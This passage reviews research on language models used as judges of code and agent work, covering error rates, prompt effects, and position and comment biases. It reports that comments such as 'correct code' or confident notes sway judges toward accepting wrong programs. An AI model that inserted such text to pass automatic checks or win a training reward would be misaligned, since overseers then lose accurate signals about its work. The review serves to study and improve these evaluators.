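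The prompt may have encouraged judges to approve the comments. It presented them as a teaching assistant's work, and the comment in its worked example was labeled "valid". It also included a warning that the comments might be invalid. Jain and colleagues give results for only this prompt, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Published rates for maths and written criteria

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic checks that supply the reward during model training. They find that language models used as checkers usually err by accepting wrong outputs. The table shows some of the error rates they collected, converted to true and false positive rates on the assumption that every study defined its rates as the survey does.

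| Judge | What it judged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | Answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems | 83.8% | 33.6% |
| A weak judge | Medical answers, against written criteria | 93.2% | 10.3% |
| A weak judge | Science answers, against written criteria | 95.6% | 19.8% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Maths solutions | 60.8% | 2.0% |

A panel of leading models supplied the ground truth for the two middle rows, so those rates measure disagreement with stronger judges and don't count any mistakes the tested judges share with the panel.

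AceMath-7B-RM erred in the opposite direction, rejecting 39.2% of correct solutions. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) report its error rates in *Noise-corrected GRPO* because they needed them to correct for a judge's mistakes during training. The test may have made this judge look strict. The wrong solutions were artificially corrupted, which could make them easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. The judge is also a reward model, which produces a score, so how often it accepts wrong solutions or rejects correct ones depends on the score required for acceptance.

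Conventional checkers can also err in either direction. On MATH-500, a program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Such programs often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. Unit tests usually err by accepting faulty programs, but when language models wrote tests for code repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a language model.

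### Judges that reject correct programs

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. The more than 700 tasks came from three public collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming exercises, and QuixBugs contains 40 classic algorithms with known defects. Each task had one correct and one faulty version.

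The researchers used three prompts. The first asked only for yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, the models accepted these shares of the correct and faulty programs:

| Judge | Yes or no: correct / faulty | With explanation: correct / faulty | With explanation and fix: correct / faulty |
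|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% / 2.4% | 41.5% / 0.0% | 26.8% / 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.8% / 2.4% | 65.9% / 1.2% | 64.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.4% / 8.5% | 76.8% / 7.3% | 65.9% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 64.1% / 6.7% | 68.9% / 14.6% | 51.2% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% / 17.1% | 13.4% / 6.7% | 15.9% / 6.1% |

On MBPP, the largest collection, the models rejected correct programs even more often. With the yes-or-no prompt, Gemini accepted 65% of the correct programs, Claude 42% and Llama 25%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair, GPT-4o accepted only 12%. The models accepted faulty programs more often on QuixBugs, where Mistral passed 40% of them under the first two prompts.

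Jin and Chen say the longer prompts trade one kind of error for the other, but for GPT-4o the trade was a very bad one. On HumanEval, the longest prompt prevented four false acceptances but caused 77 more false rejections.

The prompts behind this result made the model answer yes or no before explaining, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. That may be why the result seems to conflict with the evidence that reasoning improves judges. Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each explanation agreed with its verdict. GPT-4o's own explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it rejected the program and then explained why the program was right.

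When judges rejected correct programs, most of their explanations described a serious fault. In 48.2% of 4,190 such explanations, the judge claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13.2% described a supposed error at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about speed or style were rare.

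Some of the rejections may have been justified. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong. If those errors carried over into Jin and Chen's version, they could explain some of the 26% of "correct" programs that GPT-4o rejected under the shortest prompt. They can't explain the rise to 73% under the longest prompt, because the programs were the same.

Jin and Chen also used the judge's proposed fix to catch false rejections. They ran the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. In a new run with the longest prompt, this cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose slightly for most models. But anyone who has the benchmark's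 tests can run the program on them directly, so this doesn't show that the method would work as well without good tests.

### Human-written and model-written functions

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems, drawn from real software projects. The researchers had eight models write Java and Python functions, then had the same models judge those functions and the human originals, 2,686 in all. A function counted as correct if it passed its problem's tests. The researchers had first discarded problems whose human solution failed the tests or whose tests could be passed by an empty or trivial function.

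GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but its verdicts were only slightly better than chance. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, barely distinguished correct Java functions from wrong ones, accepting 82% of the former and 79% of the latter.

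Crupi and colleagues report that judges underrate human-written code and overrate code by models. They measured this by subtracting the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the judge accepted. If a share *s* of the functions is correct, the result is

bias = FPR · (1 − s) − (1 − TPR) · s.

All the human functions in the study had passed their tests, so *s* is 1 and the bias is minus the share that the judge rejected. It could not be positive, even for a judge biased toward human code. On Java, the bias averaged across the eight judges was −0.37 for human functions and between 0.32 and 0.42 for each model's functions. Much of this difference arises because only the models' functions included wrong ones that a judge could wrongly accept.

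A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo's bias of −0.47 means it accepted 53% of the human Java functions. The other published figures for GPT-4-turbo imply that about a third of the models' Java functions were correct and that it accepted roughly 80% of those. So it was harsher on correct human code than on correct model code, as Crupi and colleagues say. They suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the human functions may have been harder to judge, because they included solutions to problems that no model had solved.

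#### Why the judges were wrong

The researchers read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each judge. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was hallucination: the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function, or said that a requirement was missing when the function met it. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood the code. Less often, judges objected to calls to functions they weren't shown, or to matters unrelated to correctness, such as efficiency. In a few cases the judge was right and the tests had missed a fault.

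In 37% of false acceptances, the judge overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing check that the task explicitly required. In 32% it lacked information about the surrounding project, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. Missing context can't explain the poor results overall, because Crupi and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis on 80 Java and 58 Python problems that needed no outside code.

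#### Whether correct verdicts reflect understanding

A judge that accepts a correct function may have understood it or just been lucky. To find out which, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had accepted and made two new versions of each. In one, an automatic tool inserted a small bug. The other behaved exactly like the original but had a small change in its code, such as a different kind of loop, a renamed variable or an extra line with no effect.

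GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo each rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent Java versions and 36% of the equivalent Python ones. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half of the equivalent versions, so many of its correct rejections of buggy code may have had little to do with the bug.

For GPT-4-turbo, the gap between the two kinds of altered program is too large to explain in this way, so it must have recognised many of the bugs. The result may overstate its ability on ordinary code, because the test used only functions that both models had already judged correctly. Some of the false rejections may also be due to random variation, since the models did not judge the unchanged functions a second time.

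Jin and Chen instead used the judges' explanations to assess whether they understood the bugs. When the five judges correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, their explanations matched the recorded type of bug in only 44% to 65% of cases. This measure may be too strict. In one published example, a loop for counting digits stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The judge identified that condition, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the problem as missing logic rather than a wrong value.

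### What decides the direction

Jin and Chen provide the clearest test of prompt wording, because the same models judged the same programs under each prompt. Wording mattered greatly for GPT-4o and Llama, but much less for Claude and Gemini. Asking Mistral for an explanation made it more lenient on HumanEval. Crupi and colleagues also tried four prompts, and GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests on Java changed little, with kappa between 0.15 and 0.21. But kappa can stay the same while a judge shifts from one kind of error to the other.

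The share of wrong outputs is a less likely cause. It was under 8% in the Singapore study and half in the Sydney one, but a judge that sees one program at a time has no information about that share and so can't adjust to it. Zhou and colleagues gave their judges equal numbers of correct and wrong answers wherever possible and still found large differences in both error rates. The Singapore judges did see all of a generator's comments on a program together, so they may have been more likely to pass a bad comment when it appeared among good ones. None of these studies tested this by varying the mix of good and bad comments.

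There is stronger evidence that subtle errors cause false acceptances. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for obvious faults in the solutions and found that these faults became rarer as the generators became stronger, which helps explain why judges miss more of a strong generator's errors. The pattern held with different prompts and with the much larger judge Qwen3-235B. Subtle errors may also help explain why GPT-4-turbo caught most of the inserted bugs but missed half of the models' own faulty Java functions.

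False rejections depend more on the problem's difficulty. In figures that Gupta and Joshi take from the same research, the share of correct answers rejected rose from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. Unfamiliar notation can also increase false rejections, even when the problem does not change. For example, GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid plan after researchers renamed the actions.

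The effect of a judge's training is harder to isolate. AceMath-7B-RM was much stricter than the general model on MATH-500, but the two were given different wrong answers. The fine-tuning experiment by Chen and colleagues is a better test because it compared the same models before and after training. Fine-tuning apparently stopped CodeLlama from rejecting every query on one of the two SQL datasets, but not on the other.

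The Singapore and Sydney results seem to conflict, but a tendency to judge code faulty too readily could explain both. A model with this tendency would accept wrong comments in Singapore, where accepting one usually meant agreeing that a student's program had a particular fault, and reject correct programs in Sydney, where rejecting one meant claiming that it had a fault. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and it can't cover every case, since GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions. A direct test would give the same judges both programs and criticisms of those programs, and measure how often they accept wrong ones and reject correct ones of each kind.

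## What irrelevant features change a verdict

Renaming a variable or adding a comment does not change what a program does, so a judge of correctness should give the same verdict before and after. Researchers test this by changing only one feature, which can't affect correctness, and counting the verdicts that change. If the verdicts on two equivalent programs differ, one must be wrong, so researchers can find errors without knowing whether the programs are correct.

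The size of the effect depends on whether it is measured by the number of verdicts that change or by the change in the acceptance rate. If adding a comment to each program makes a judge accept ten programs it had rejected and reject ten it had accepted, twenty verdicts have changed but the acceptance rate is the same. Many studies publish only the acceptance rates before and after, which give only the minimum number of verdicts that changed.

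### Names, comments and unused code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on programs submitted to beginners' programming contests. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 problems, took one correct and one wrong solution to each, and removed all comments. They then made six altered versions of each program and asked the judges to reason briefly before giving a verdict. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted correct and wrong Python programs.

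| Change to the program | GPT-4o: correct / wrong | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct / wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct / wrong | Llama 3.1 70B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 36.9% | 79.7% / 36.5% | 64.2% / 19.3% | 49.0% / 16.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% / 49.0% | 88.1% / 48.2% | 82.8% / 34.7% | 83.3% / 41.9% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% / 39.2% | 81.3% / 39.8% | 63.2% / 18.7% | 46.2% / 16.5% |
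| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% / 44.6% | 84.3% / 48.2% | 73.0% / 31.0% | 50.0% / 18.1% |
| One unused function added | 77.7% / 32.8% | 81.6% / 43.2% | 60.7% / 19.8% | 44.4% / 17.2% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% / 29.0% | 76.0% / 32.2% | 53.2% / 13.2% | 49.5% / 15.1% |
| False comments about what the code does | 60.5% / 17.5% | 68.8% / 23.5% | 48.7% / 14.5% | 24.5% / 7.0% |

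Adding the comment "correct code" made all six general-purpose judges more lenient in all five languages. False comments about the code's purpose made them harsher in every case but one, changing acceptance rates by 15.3 percentage points on average. Comments saying a beginner wrote the code usually made judges harsher by a smaller amount, though these comments also warned that the code might contain mistakes. Renaming variables made judges more lenient in 80% of cases. Crediting the code to an expert or adding a single unused function had small, mixed effects.

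The judges had to say whether the program did its task, and a comment doesn't affect that, though a human reviewer would rightly object to one that contradicts the code. In one published example, the judge copied the comment's false description into its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting a correct program.

Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. With false comments, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Python programs fell by 24 points, but it also caught more of the wrong ones, so its accuracy across both kinds fell only from 73.9% to 71.5%. Llama's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.7% when every program was labelled "correct code", because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs and the comment offset this. The comments affected how readily the judges accepted programs more than how well they told correct programs from wrong ones.

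In two further tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Python programs. Giving variables random names of two or more letters made the judge more lenient, and longer names had a stronger effect. Adding eight unused functions raised the share of wrong programs it accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. These programs were more than five times their original length, so length alone may explain the result. Moon and colleagues did not test whether indentation or spacing matters.

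They conclude that larger models are no more robust. False comments shifted Llama 3.1 70B's rates by 19.1 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.7. But the smaller model already accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs, so its rate had little room to fall. Models specialised in code were also affected. With the "correct code" comment, CodeLlama-34B accepted every correct Python program and 98% of the wrong ones. None of these judges is a reasoning model, and all date from early 2025 or before.

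People who stand to gain from a favourable verdict can also mislead judges deliberately.

### Notes about one of two answers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the answers the same and changed how the prompt described them. They used the 5,352 pairs from CodeJudgeBench and showed each pair in both orders. In each test they added a short note about the two answers. One note called the first answer a refined revision and the second the original draft. Others said that the first answer followed an expert handbook, had a confident tone, or was long and detailed. The notes always attributed these qualities to the first answer, whether or not it was correct.

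A judge unaffected by order or notes would choose the first answer half the time. The shares below are calculated from the published accuracies for the two orders. Each cell lists the shares for code generation, code repair and test generation, in that order.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chooses the first answer | Qwen3-4B chooses the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% / 59% / 62% | 46% / 47% / 44% |
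| Follows an expert handbook | 77% / 78% / 81% | 50% / 53% / 41% |
| Refined revision | 85% / 84% / 87% | 56% / 58% / 44% |
| Confident tone | 92% / 90% / 88% | 55% / 55% / 52% |
| Long and detailed | 29% / 45% / 25% | 39% / 44% / 31% |

Even without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder tended to favour the first answer and Qwen3 the second. The note about tone made Qwen2.5-Coder choose almost entirely by position. On code generation, it was right 93% of the time when the correct answer came first and 8% when it came second.

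The direction of some of these effects was hard to predict. Judges often favour longer answers, and Moon and colleagues found that longer code gained approval, but here a note saying that an answer was long counted against it. A note saying that 90% of developers had preferred the first answer's style made the judges less likely to choose that answer in five of the six combinations of judge and task.

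Some of the notes have some relevance. If one program really is a corrected version of another, that is a reason to prefer it, and a person might do the same. But the judges gave too much weight to an unsupported remark when they could examine both programs. The notes affected Qwen3 most when the programs were hard to judge. On code repair with the correct answer first, the "refined" note raised Qwen3's accuracy from 94.4% to 97.6% on easy pairs and from 43.0% to 61.6% on hard ones.

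Qwen3 gave a usable verdict only 44.4% of the time, compared with 99.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder. In many of the other cases, Qwen3 kept writing until it reached its length limit or began solving the programming problem itself. Only usable verdicts count toward the accuracy figures. If the notes affected which pairs got a usable verdict from Qwen3, some of its apparent shifts come from a change in the sample.

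The paper also gives results for a GPT model, but these can't count as evidence. In all 12 conditions, with and without notes, GPT's overall accuracy is higher than Qwen3's by a fixed amount for each task: 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for repair and 19.03 for test generation. Separate measurements would not produce the same gap to two decimal places so many times. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder don't show this pattern, but the problem is a reason to treat the whole paper with some caution.

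Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard also ran each comparison twice without changing anything. On code generation, Qwen2.5-Coder repeated its verdict 59% of the time without a note and 86% with the note about tone. A judge that picked the first answer 92% of the time without reading either program would repeat its verdict 85% of the time, so the bias probably explains the higher consistency.

### The order of the answers

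In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported strong order effects in all the judges it tested, most of which favoured the first answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended this to 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. Both benchmarks test which answer a judge prefers rather than whether the answer is correct.

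They separate three properties of a judge:

- Repetition stability is the share of verdicts that match the judge's most common verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (always the first answer) to 1 (always the second).

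For preference fairness, let *p* be the number of inconsistent pairs in which the judge favoured the first position, and *r* the number in which it favoured the second. The raw score multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs, which simplifies to a plain difference:

r · r / (r + p) − p · p / (r + p) = r − p.

Shi and colleagues then rescale this to run from −1 to 1. If the extremes are the cases where all *n* pairs go one way or the other, the result is (r − p) / n.

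| Judge | MT-Bench: stability / consistency / fairness | DevBench: stability / consistency / fairness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 / 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.83 / −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 / 0.82 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.76 / 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 / 0.80 / −0.05 | 0.99 / 0.89 / −0.03 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 / 0.76 / −0.04 | 0.93 / 0.84 / −0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 / 0.57 / 0.18 | 0.90 / 0.23 / 0.75 |

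On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku usually gave the same verdict when shown the same prompt again, but when the order of the two answers was swapped, it stuck with the same answer only 23% of the time. Nearly all of its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came second. Most judges were similarly stable on repeated prompts, so random variation can't explain the order effects. The bias also depended on the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench, so a correction measured on one would not have worked on the other.

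Shi and colleagues report that judges become more consistent as the gap in quality between the answers grows. This is plausible, but their way of measuring the gap partly guarantees it. They calculate the gap from how often the judge prefers each answer and count every inconsistent pair as a tie, so a judge that is often inconsistent will make any two sets of answers look close in quality. Qwen3's results on CodeJudgeBench are better evidence because the labels came from tests. On code generation without any notes, the order of the answers changed Qwen3's accuracy by less than one point on easy pairs and by 12 points on hard ones.

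The order in which two answers appear still affects the verdicts of some newer models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs, a version of Qwen3-4B on 44.4%, and the older Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

#### What an average hides

Many studies, including CodeJudgeBench, show each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs this way:

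| | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% |
| Judge B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 70% |

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, seeing every pair in both orders. Judge A picks the better answer in both orders on 70 pairs and the worse answer in both orders on the other 30. Judge B picks the better answer in both orders on 40 pairs, but on the other 60 its choice depends entirely on which answer comes first. Both judges average 70% accuracy. If only pairs judged correctly in both orders count, Judge A scores 70% and Judge B scores 40%. A user might still prefer Judge B, because discarding its inconsistent verdicts leaves 40 pairs that are all judged correctly, whereas the user can't tell Judge A's 30 mistakes from its 70 correct verdicts.

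Averaging hides an even larger effect for Qwen2.5-Coder. Adding the note about tone increased how often the model chose the first answer from 58% to 92%, but its average accuracy on code generation fell only from 52.6% to 50.5%.

### Checking an agent's work against written criteria

A judge of an AI agent often has to check a long record of actions against a list of specific requirements. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench to test this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Each of the benchmark's 2,458 items contains an agent's output, one criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets it. The output is a research report in 1,615 items and a record of coding work in 843. The reports average about 7,000 tokens and the coding records about 49,000.

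In one example, a user asks an agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent's hidden instructions forbid sharing the key or mentioning this rule. The agent refuses, but cites the rule as its reason. The judge is supposed to assess whether the agent avoided revealing its instructions, but wrongly passes the agent because refusing was right.

Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The best judge on research reports was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 94.7%, and the best on coding records was GPT-5.4, with 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, respectively, against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. Other recent models scored lower on coding, including Claude Opus 4.7 (85.0%) and Qwen3.5-27B (74.0%).

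The judges' two main mistakes were accepting partial evidence as full compliance and adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Claude tended to be too lenient. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was the strict one.

These three judges shared 16.1% of their errors on research and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues call this overlap surprisingly low, though it is higher than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors two judges both made as a share of all errors either made, independent judges with the same accuracy would overlap by only about 4% on research and 7% on coding.

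#### Wording and batching

Peng and colleagues tested six of the judges with their standard prompt, a flexible prompt that allowed equivalent wording, and a strict prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance. On coding records, switching from the standard prompt to the strict one raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible prompt lowered five of the six scores, by up to 8.1 points. On research reports, no score changed by more than four points.

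Unlike renaming a variable, switching between these prompts alters the meaning, so some change in the verdicts is reasonable. But the same instruction helped some judges and harmed others on identical material. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on coding, had the second-largest change. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding items, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

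Asking about several criteria at once saves money because the judge reads the long record only once. On research reports, this had small and mixed effects. On coding records, every judge lost accuracy, often by ten points or more, when it checked four or five criteria together. A benchmark score measured one criterion at a time may therefore overstate how well a judge will work when it checks several at once.

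### What the remedies recovered

Moon and colleagues had the judge write test cases before giving a verdict. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at least three inputs with expected outputs, then worked through the program on each one in text, without running it. The average shift caused by the six changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, because the judge accepted 64% of the correct programs instead of 80%. It may have been relying on wrong expected outputs. On CodeJudgeBench, the same model had identified the test with the right output only 53% of the time.

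When two systems are compared over many pairs of outputs, showing each pair in both orders cancels a steady preference for one position. It doesn't make the individual verdicts reliable, and Shi and colleagues point out that counting inconsistent pairs as ties doesn't remove the bias either. Swapping also doesn't correct for a boastful comment inside a program, because the comment moves with the program. Shi and colleagues describe methods that can eliminate position bias by changing how a model handles position internally, but these require access to the model's workings, which companies don't provide for most leading models.

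Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning first makes a judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's verdicts depended much less on order when its trained reasoning was turned on. On more general tasks, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that extreme order effects were less common when judges compared two answers without writing out their reasoning first. The results may differ because training a model to reason at length has a different effect from only prompting it to, but neither study tested this.

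Majority voting, in which the same judge answers several times, improved accuracy on RuVerBench, more on coding than on research. Three to five votes gave most of the benefit. Further votes added little because voting only averages out random variation. It doesn't correct consistent errors, such as a judge misreading a criterion the same way each time.

The simplest remedy is to remove the irrelevant feature before judging. Four of the six changes Moon and colleagues made were comments, and deleting them would restore the original programs exactly. This seems to do little harm, since removing comments lowered average accuracy on CodeJudgeBench by only one point. A program could also standardise variable names and delete unused functions, but none of these studies tested whether that would make verdicts more accurate.

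## How accurate a judge has to be

Deleting comments and swapping the order of answers reduce a judge's errors but don't eliminate them. How much the remaining errors matter depends on whether the judge's verdicts are used to choose among samples, guide a search, measure a model or reward it in training.

### Choosing among samples

Suppose that a system samples programs one at a time and returns the first one the judge accepts. Let *p* be the share of the generator's programs that are correct, *t* the judge's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. A sampled program is both correct and accepted with probability *pt*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The chance that the first accepted program is correct is therefore

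pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 67% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it accepted only 2% of the wrong answers, that share would rise to 95%. If it instead accepted every correct answer but still 20% of the wrong ones, the share would rise only to 68%.

The result is the judge's precision, from which Lu and colleagues calculate how much a judge adds. Drawing more samples does not raise it, but does make it more likely that the judge accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a correct program from *N* samples, if accepting none counts as a failure:

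precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

| Samples | f = 0.2 | f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 92.6% |
| No limit | 67.1% | 95.3% |

With the weaker judge, the second five samples add only four points.

The precision formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the ratio of correct programs to wrong ones. A judge multiplies the generator's odds by *t*/*f*. The accuracy it needs therefore depends heavily on the generator. If the judge accepts 95% of correct programs, these are the highest false positive rates at which 95% of accepted programs are correct:

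| Generator's share of correct programs | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 45% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 73.8% of correct HumanEval programs and 2.4% of faulty ones, a ratio of about 31. If 30% of a generator's programs were correct, 93% of the programs accepted at those rates would be correct, even though the judge would reject about a quarter of the correct ones. GPT-4-turbo's ratio on Java functions was 1.4, which would raise the same generator's share of correct programs to only 38%. The two models judged different programs, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot than the faults in the broken versions of HumanEval programs. Still, a strict judge can be very useful when more samples are easy to generate.

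#### When problems differ in difficulty

These calculations assume that every sample has the same chance of being correct, and that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong sample. In practice, some problems are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B gives the correct answer in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

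Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time on half of its problems and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, and with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, 67% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are correct. If the system keeps sampling until the judge accepts a program, the share of returned programs that are correct falls to 52% with up to five attempts. It falls to 44% with no limit, because the system eventually returns a wrong program for every problem the generator can't solve.

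Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this decline in real programs. They used HumanEval's original tests to accept or reject programs, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The share of returned programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, because the easy problems were solved early and the hard ones remained. Accepted programs from weaker models were also wrong more often. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer, however many samples they generated.

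The judge in that study was a set of tests, but the same limit applies to a language model that accepts wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by returning a wrong program. If a correct program has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −*c*, returning accepted programs is worthwhile only when precision exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). When a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, precision has to exceed 80%. At that level of harm, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even when computation was treated as free. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

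#### Asking the judge again

A judge that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again, and other judges often make the same mistake. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can then lower precision, if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

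For example, suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time. For 40% of the wrong answers, it accepts each one 80% of the time, and it never accepts the others. With a single verdict per answer, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones. With a majority vote over many verdicts, it accepts all the correct answers but also 40% of the wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, voting lowers precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 55% to 52%. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

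Re-ranking returns the program with the highest score instead of the first acceptable one, so as the number of samples grows, only the judge's accuracy at the very top of its scale matters. Re-ranking can do better than the precision formula suggests if the highest scores go mainly to correct programs, but it does worse if a few wrong programs get the highest scores of all.

Iyengar recommends measuring a system on a small labelled sample and using the results to choose the models, the number of samples and the number of judge calls. Across several tests, this method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

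### Guiding a search

A search uses the judge's scores to decide what the generator should try next. In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared re-ranking with two kinds of search, iterative correction and tree search. Iterative correction is the loop described earlier, in which the generator repeatedly revises the judge's top choice. Tree search builds a program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It takes the unfinished program with the highest score and has the generator propose possible next steps, then complete the program from each one. The judge scores the completed programs, and each step gets the best score among its completions. The search ends when a complete program enters its list of candidates.

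To find out how accurate the judge had to be, they first simulated one. It compared each program's result with the right answer to obtain a true score *s* between 0 and 1. It then returned *s* with probability τ and 1 − *s* otherwise, so a higher τ meant a more accurate judge.

Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. On the SQL questions, all three methods needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat a single answer from the generator. Chen and colleagues conclude that tree search and iterative correction both need a judge that is at least 90% accurate to improve much on re-ranking. Their detailed results support this for tree search, which did worst of the three up to 0.8 and overtook the others at about 0.9. But iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the judge was perfect.

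Search needs a more accurate judge partly because it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge has a 10% chance of giving each wrong program a top score, independently each time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 wrong programs gets a top score.

#### Results with real judges

Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with language models as judges. The table shows the percentage of SQL questions that each method answered correctly, first on Spider and then on BIRD. Without a judge, a single answer was correct for 62.3% of the Spider questions and 16.0% of the BIRD questions.

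| Judge | Re-ranking: Spider / BIRD | Iterative correction: Spider / BIRD | Tree search: Spider / BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, program only | 57.5 / 13.3 | 51.7 / 13.3 | 55.5 / 13.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, program only | 58.3 / 18.0 | 52.7 / 17.3 | 56.2 / 14.0 |
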